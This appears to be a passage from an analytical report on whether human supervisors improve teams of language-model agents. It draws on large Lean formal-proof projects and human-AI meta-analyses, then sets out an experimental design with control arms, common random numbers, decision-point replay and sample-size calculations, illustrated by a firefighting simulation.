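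After about 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three statements and judged 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead shelved those 47 and moved nearly everyone to the remaining 10, which the team proved in about 70 minutes before returning to the harder ones. The helpers increasingly created smaller tasks for themselves and took them without waiting for the lead.

The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. When little else remained, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks, nested up to 10 levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. The complete proof passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

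The 2004 system flagged coordination decisions like these for people. Shelving 47 statements meant dropping plans that were going badly, and moving the helpers meant finding work for team members who had none worth doing. The fixed token rule could do these things only if an engineer had written the conditions in advance.

The quality of the decisions is harder to judge. Sending 750 helpers to a task with a supposed 1% chance of success was less bold than it looks, because almost nothing else remained for them to do and the project could not succeed without that task. There was also no comparison run of 1,000 agents without a lead. The helpers increasingly found their own work, so some of the success may have come from the shared database, which let any agent see what the others had finished.

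The agents often greatly overestimated how hard tasks were. On the fifth morning of the August run, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they proved the last part that evening. Later, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that they had expected to take weeks, mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. Deciding when to drop a task depends on such estimates. If the lead had permanently abandoned everything that the helpers called too hard, the project would have failed.

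### What the two runs can and cannot show

The 1,000-agent run shows that a team of language-model agents can finish a very large project without anyone steering it along the way. It does not show that Peng's instructions were useless in August, because the second team had a newer model and far more agents. If "dozens" means 50, the August team spent about 13,000 agent-hours on the proof and the second team nearly 29,000, so extra agents account for much of the time saved. The second team also started with 59 milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved.

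The milestones matter most here, because people are supposed to have an advantage in dividing problems. Zhang and colleagues divided the problem at the top level, and the agents made all the smaller divisions, including splitting Langlands–Tunnell into 2,418 pieces. But in August the agents had worked out the whole structure of the proof from a one-line goal, using a published human proof as a guide.

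A project with no unsupervised arm cannot show that its supervisor added value, even if the supervisor's decisions were sensible. Anthropic's announcement gives no date for either of Peng's instructions. Even with dates, it would be unclear whether the agents would have turned to Mazur's theorem that week anyway, or whether the instruction delayed something more urgent. The 1,000-agent run had no supervised arm, so it cannot show whether a mathematician working with the lead would have shortened or lengthened the 28.7 hours it took.

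Moving the August team to Prove2Me is the human contribution most likely to have made a difference, because the agents had stalled before the move and succeeded after it. This comparison comes from a single project, and other parts of the set-up may have changed too. Still, the agents' problem was losing track of the project, and the platform gave them a record of it.

The platform did not solve every coordination problem. When Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the August proof, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word, and that agents had redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. Prove2Me kept each proof separate so that many agents could work at once, but as a result the agents shared little. Neither the agents nor the people watching them fixed the duplication during the run.

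Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, used another mix of human and agent control. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes the company's translation of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom said that the staff imposed a hierarchy but did not dictate what every agent did. The agents found their own tasks and worked out which ones they could do in parallel. An expert on the staff at first taught them what good Lean code looks like, but the company's chief executive, Carina Hong, said they later picked this up on their own.

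This account shows how people and agents divided the work, but Axiom did not report a version without the hierarchy or the expert. We therefore can't tell whether the hierarchy prevented the kind of confusion that stopped Anthropic's first attempts, or whether the agents would have succeeded without it.

### Goals, stalls and a shrinking remainder

On one reading, these projects show people's job changing. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes "teams of humans setting the strategy, and Claude executing the work". In the Fermat projects, people chose the theorem and fixed runs that stalled. Before the 1,000-agent run, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because their shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. People then gave each agent its own virtual machine. A team that has lost track of its progress is badly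 placed to report the problem, so someone outside it may notice first.

On the other reading, these jobs are what remains for people, and fewer remain each time. People had to replace the agents' method of sharing work in August, but in the second run the lead set one up in 10 minutes. People also offered occasional encouragement in August, while in the second run a program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. In February 2026, Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* reported that agents still needed heavy human intervention to catch errors. Nine months later, 1,000 agents with no researcher directing the work completed one of the largest proofs ever checked by computer.

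The second reading fits the mathematics projects better. Setting the goal is important, but it is not a coordination decision, because it does not determine how the team's work fits together. Someone who says people will always choose the goals has therefore given up much of the original claim. People did make a real contribution to coordination by repairing stalls. But an engineer can build each repair into the next system, as Zhang and colleagues did with the separate machines and the shared database, so people will be needed for repairs only while new kinds of stall keep appearing.

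Mathematics also suits agent teams unusually well. Lean checks whether each piece of work is correct, so the team doesn't need a supervisor to catch bad proofs. Agachan and colleagues' reports had no such check on their main conclusions, and the managers' interventions did harm there. A theorem also gets no harder to prove if it is left for a day, so the lead could shelve 47 of its 60 tasks and lose almost nothing, whereas a fire chief who left 47 of 60 burning buildings for an hour would lose many of them. Finally, everything the agents needed to know was already in text.

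So there is much less evidence in the case of fire engines. A language-model lead probably knows enough to treat the solvents as a reason to change the plan, but nobody has shown that it can weigh them well against the school and the refinery with minutes to decide and no way to check the answer. If it can, the chief may help most by telling the lead about the solvents in one sentence and letting it choose the engines. Otherwise, the chief has to give the order directly, as supervisors did in 2004.

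## How to test whether a supervisor adds value

An experiment could settle whether the fire chief should tell a lead agent about the solvents or send the engines to them directly. Researchers would run the same fires under each arrangement and count the buildings saved. Choosing the comparisons is hard, because a supervised team can do well for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's judgement.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

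*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI systems alone, and the two working together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

One experiment shows how an incomplete comparison can mislead. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, software with 73%, and people advised by the software with 69%. Comparing the advised people only with unaided people would show a gain of 14 points and miss that they did 4 points worse than the software alone. The same set-up with bird photographs produced a real gain, with accuracy of 81% for people, 73% for the software and 90% for the two together.

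The two cases fit a wider pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its results by 0.54. The combination also lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, but gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Sending a fire engine to one of three fires is a choice between fixed options, while writing a strategy the day before is closer to creating something.

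These figures don't transfer directly to agent teams. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, but a supervisor leaves most decisions to the agents. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance, which is too few to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction, so people working with AI might no longer have been doing worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the loss again in experiments with generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without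 the outlying experiments. Combinations that divided the work between people and AI did better (p = 0.031), though the studies differ in many other ways that could explain this.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on what the AI does alone. For a supervisor of 20 fire engines, only the comparison with the AI alone matters, because no one is proposing that the supervisor drive all 20 without AI.

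### Five arms

A good test needs a baseline of the agents working alone and three further comparisons, each ruling out a different explanation for the supervised team's success. The scores below are invented.

| Arm | Buildings saved | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 50 | The team would have done as well without a supervisor |
| Agents with a supervisor | 58 | |
| Agents with a scripted rule that acts whenever the supervisor did | 52 | Any sensible change at those moments would have helped |
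| Agents with the supervisor's extra information | 55 | The supervisor only passed on facts |
| Agents with a stronger heuristic | 57 | The supervisor only made up for a poor rule |

The supervisor adds 8 buildings in this example. A scripted rule provides 2 of them, and the extra facts provide 5. The stronger heuristic provides 7, so an engineer could use it to replace most of the supervisor's contribution. The three gains total more than 8 because they overlap.

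The team in the agents-alone arm has to be set up to work without a supervisor. If its agents still flag decisions and wait for answers that never come, it will do badly and the test will overstate the supervisor's value. People can still do work other than coordination in this arm. Robinson and colleagues sensibly kept a person reviewing the robots' finds in both conditions. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so removing the reviewer would have tested how well software recognises objects.

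For the scripted arm, researchers record when the supervisor acted in each mission. They then rerun the mission without the supervisor and apply a fixed rule at those moments, such as sending the nearest free engine to the largest fire. Because the timing is the same, the 6-building gap between 52 and 58 reflects what the supervisor chose to do. Applying the rule at random moments in a second version would show whether the supervisor's timing helped.

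The information arm is the hardest to build. If the chief selects which facts to pass to the agents, the chief has already exercised judgement. The agents should get everything the chief saw and heard, including irrelevant radio traffic, at the moment the chief got it. Language-model agents can take in most of this directly. What the chief knew beforehand is harder to supply, but researchers can interview the chief before the mission and give the agents the transcript.

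Engineers should choose the stronger heuristic before anyone sees the results. If they try ten heuristics and report the best, luck will inflate its score. If they test only a weak heuristic, the supervisor will seem to add more value than is warranted. This could have happened in the swarm study by Kolling and colleagues, where the result depended on the algorithm.

An organisation that already has the stronger heuristic would also want a sixth arm, in which a supervisor oversees the team using that heuristic, to measure what the supervisor adds. If the team scores 57 alone and 58 with a supervisor, the supervisor may not be worth employing. A supervised score of 64 would show that the supervisor contributes something the heuristic does not.

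### Giving every arm the same fires

A simulator uses random numbers to decide where fires start and whether a roof catches, so a supervised team might do better only because it got easier fires. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting missions with and without a supervisor from the same seed, a number that fixes the simulator's sequence of random numbers.

The benefit depends on how closely the two scores then move together. If X and Y are the scores of the two arms, the variance of the difference is

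Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose each arm's score has a standard deviation of 20 buildings. If the arms face unrelated fires, their scores are uncorrelated and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √800, or about 28 buildings. If both arms face the same fires and their scores have a correlation of 0.72, that standard deviation falls to about 15.

Reusing a seed often fails to achieve this, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. Most simulators take random numbers from a single list in order. If the chief redirects an engine and the simulator uses an extra number to calculate the engine's journey time, a different number decides every later chance event, including whether the school roof catches fire. From then on, the two missions have unrelated luck.

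Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "school roof, minute 12". The roof then gets the same number in both missions, whatever the engines have done. An event that happens in only one mission doesn't change the numbers for other events. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method in disease models and found that some comparisons needed less than a tenth as many runs.

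Researchers can test the simulator by giving it an order that does nothing but still draws a random number. If the number of buildings saved changes, the order has shifted the random numbers used for later events. The average over many missions would still be correct, but comparisons of individual missions would mean little.

Using the same seed does not guarantee that two runs of a scenario will be identical. Language-model agents may respond differently to the same message, and a person who has seen a fire once will handle it differently the second time. Each supervisor should therefore face a given scenario only once, and the agents should run it on their own from the same seed.

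### Replay from a decision point

Comparing whole missions shows whether the supervisor helped, but not which orders did. To find that out, researchers can copy the simulation at the moment of a decision and run it forward under each choice.

Suppose the team flags the refinery decision at minute 14. The test would work like this:

1. The simulator saves its complete state, and the agents record what they would do. The chief doesn't see their choice.
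2. The mission continues until the chief answers, four minutes later.
3. The simulator returns to minute 14 and runs forward many times under three versions: the agents' choice immediately, the chief's choice immediately, and the chief's choice after the real four-minute delay.

Suppose these versions save 58, 61 and 59.5 buildings on average. The chief's choice saves 3 more buildings than the agents' choice, which is the difference in decision quality. The delay loses 1.5 buildings, so asking the chief saves 1.5 more overall.

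*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test whether language models could correct an agent's mistakes. The researchers collected 62 failed runs by an agent doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Another model read each run and replaced one action. The agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, as a placebo. The placebo was needed because agents sometimes recover unaided. When the researchers restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

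In one failed run, seven of the 13 models tested replaced an incomplete email with one that made all five continuations succeed, compared with one in five under the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three in five under the placebo. Without the replay, that change might have looked like a reasonable correction.

Replay has also been useful outside the laboratory. Waymo, the self-driving car company, simulated what its cars would have done if their human operators had not taken over (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). More than 99.9% of takeovers would have ended without contact anyway, and most had nothing to do with safety. But over 6.1 million miles in 2019, the simulations found 29 cases in which the car would probably have touched or hit something.

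Waymo's simulations had to cover only a few seconds but still needed a model of how other drivers would react. Replaying a fire means simulating an hour or more, so the result depends much more on whether the simulator models the spread of fire realistically.

Researchers also have to decide who controls the team after the replayed decision. If the agents take over in every version, the comparison measures the effect of that order alone, but it can undervalue an order that was the first step of a plan. For example, a chief might clear a street at minute 14 in order to send six engines down it at minute 20. If the agents never send the engines, clearing the street will appear to have no benefit. Replaying the chief's next few orders together would avoid this, provided they still make sense in the new run.

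Language-model teams can also be replayed, but not by rerunning the whole mission. According to *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), the models would write different reports the second time, which could change the outcome. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) feeds the team its recorded results up to the chosen point, checks that each one matches the request, and only then lets the agents run live. *DoVer* (2025) describes a web page where a person can pick an agent, edit one of its messages and continue from there. Adding saved states to an existing team took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

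### Spotting, choosing and acting in time

To add value, a supervisor has to notice a decision worth changing, choose a better one, and make the change in time. A low score could come from failing at any of these steps, and each failure calls for a different remedy.

To measure spotting, researchers need to know which decisions were worth changing. After the mission, they can replay every coordination decision with the best alternative that a slow, thorough planner can find. Suppose the team made 200 decisions, and in 12 of them a different choice would have saved at least one more building. If the chief changed 10 decisions and 6 were among those 12, the chief caught half of the opportunities and raised 4 false alarms. The researchers should measure the size of each opportunity with new runs, because luck probably contributed to the result of any alternative that came out best in the first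 set.

To measure choosing separately, they can pause the simulation, point to the decision, and give the chief as long as needed. A chief who chooses well in this test but adds nothing in live missions needs better flags or more time. A chief who chooses badly even with this help should probably leave that kind of decision to the agents.

*ReplayRCA* provides some evidence that a supervisor can be better at diagnosing a failure afterwards than at preventing it during the run. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, without knowing whether the runs would fail, and allowed each model one intervention. On the 62 failed runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it read the whole run afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it watched live (p = 0.002). When watching live, it often intervened early to make the agent look something up, and the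 agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap. People may differ from models here, but a supervisor's ability to explain a failure afterwards doesn't show that they would have prevented it.

In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, all participants watched the same recordings, so differences in timing had to come from the participants themselves. The study also shows why confidence can't be used to judge results. The novices' interventions helped least, yet among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for those in between.

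### How many missions and how many people

Suppose researchers want to detect a gain of 5 buildings, and the difference between paired missions has a standard deviation of 15. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive, counting errors in both directions, and want an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 71 pairs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Estimating the standard deviation from the data adds about two pairs. Without matched fires, the standard deviation of 28 from the earlier example would raise the number of pairs to about 250. With matched fires, halving the gain to 2.5 buildings would quadruple the number to about 283.

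At 15 minutes each, 71 supervised missions take about 18 hours, so one person could finish them in a week. But the result would describe only that person. Someone unusually good at the job will be good across missions, so the 71 results are not independent evidence about supervisors in general.

The problem grows with the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. If that share is ρ and each person does m missions, the number of missions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.2.

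| Missions per person | People needed | Supervised missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 43 | 86 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 27 | 17 | 459 |

Fewer than 15 people would not be enough, however many missions each person does. Under the same assumption, the 81 supervised runs by DEFACTO's three participants provide about as much information as 13 independent runs.

Published analyses sometimes treat repeated results from the same person as independent. Jiang and colleagues had 108 results from 27 participants and tested whether expertise affected timing as if each result came from a different person. The difference they found may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests.

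The same caution applies to replay. A computer can simulate the outcome of the refinery decision 900 times and reduce the uncertainty about its value to half a building. Although this is very good evidence about that chief's decision, it provides almost no evidence about other chiefs.

### Who supervises, and with what tools

Simulated people are useful for checking that the equipment works, or for finding out how slow a supervisor can be before the team's performance drops. They can't show that real people choose well, because a programmer decides how good the simulated choices are, as with the coded stand-ins of 2004. Using a language model as the supervisor avoids that problem, but the result then describes the model rather than people.

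Training can change whether a human supervisor adds value. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone when people got feedback and 0.17 below when they didn't, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

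The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its advice, at 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Still, the contrast raises a plausible objection to any test that uses beginners.

Replay can give supervisors the feedback that real missions lack. After each practice mission, the chief could see how many buildings each order saved or lost, and training could continue until the chief's results stopped improving. The test missions should then use new scenarios. Testing both novices and trained operators would show whether training affects the result. The engineers should get about as much time to improve the agents' heuristic as the operators get to train.

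The supervisor's display can also affect the results, so each supervisor would ideally work with two different displays, one at a time. If the results differed greatly between the two, the experiment would mostly be testing the display.

Some displays also suggest what to do. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that recommends the operator's next action. Operators believed they could manage 7.5 drones on average with it and 6.8 without it. These are their own estimates, so they don't show that the drones performed better. When a supervisor has software like this, the experiment needs another arm in which the agents follow the advice automatically. Otherwise, improvements due to the software may be credited to the supervisor.

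### Disasters that averages hide

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including even when they lower average accuracy, if they prevent rare but very serious errors. An ordinary experiment would probably miss this benefit.

Suppose the chief's interference loses one building in a normal mission but saves 60 in a disaster, which happens in one mission out of 50. The average gain is 0.02 × 60 − 0.98 × 1 = 0.22 buildings per mission. There is a 24% chance that 71 missions will include no disaster, in which case the chief will look purely harmful. Detecting the average gain reliably would take about 12,000 missions, even if nothing else varied.

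Creating the disasters on purpose takes much less effort. Researchers could run 40 normal missions and 40 with a serious failure, such as a burst water main or a frozen map, and estimate the chief's effect in each group. They would then weight the two results by how often such failures happen in reality. If nobody knows the real rate, they can calculate the break-even point. In this example, the chief is worth having if disasters happen in more than about one mission in 61. A fire department can more easily judge whether disasters are that common than interpret an average of 0.22.

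Supervisors who expect a disaster in half the missions will watch for one, so the researchers should not reveal the proportion. They could also add normal missions that they don't analyse, so that supervisors rarely see a disaster. The person who invents the failures should not be the person who wrote the agents' heuristic, because an engineer who thinks of a burst water main while designing the test probably already thought of it while designing the agents.
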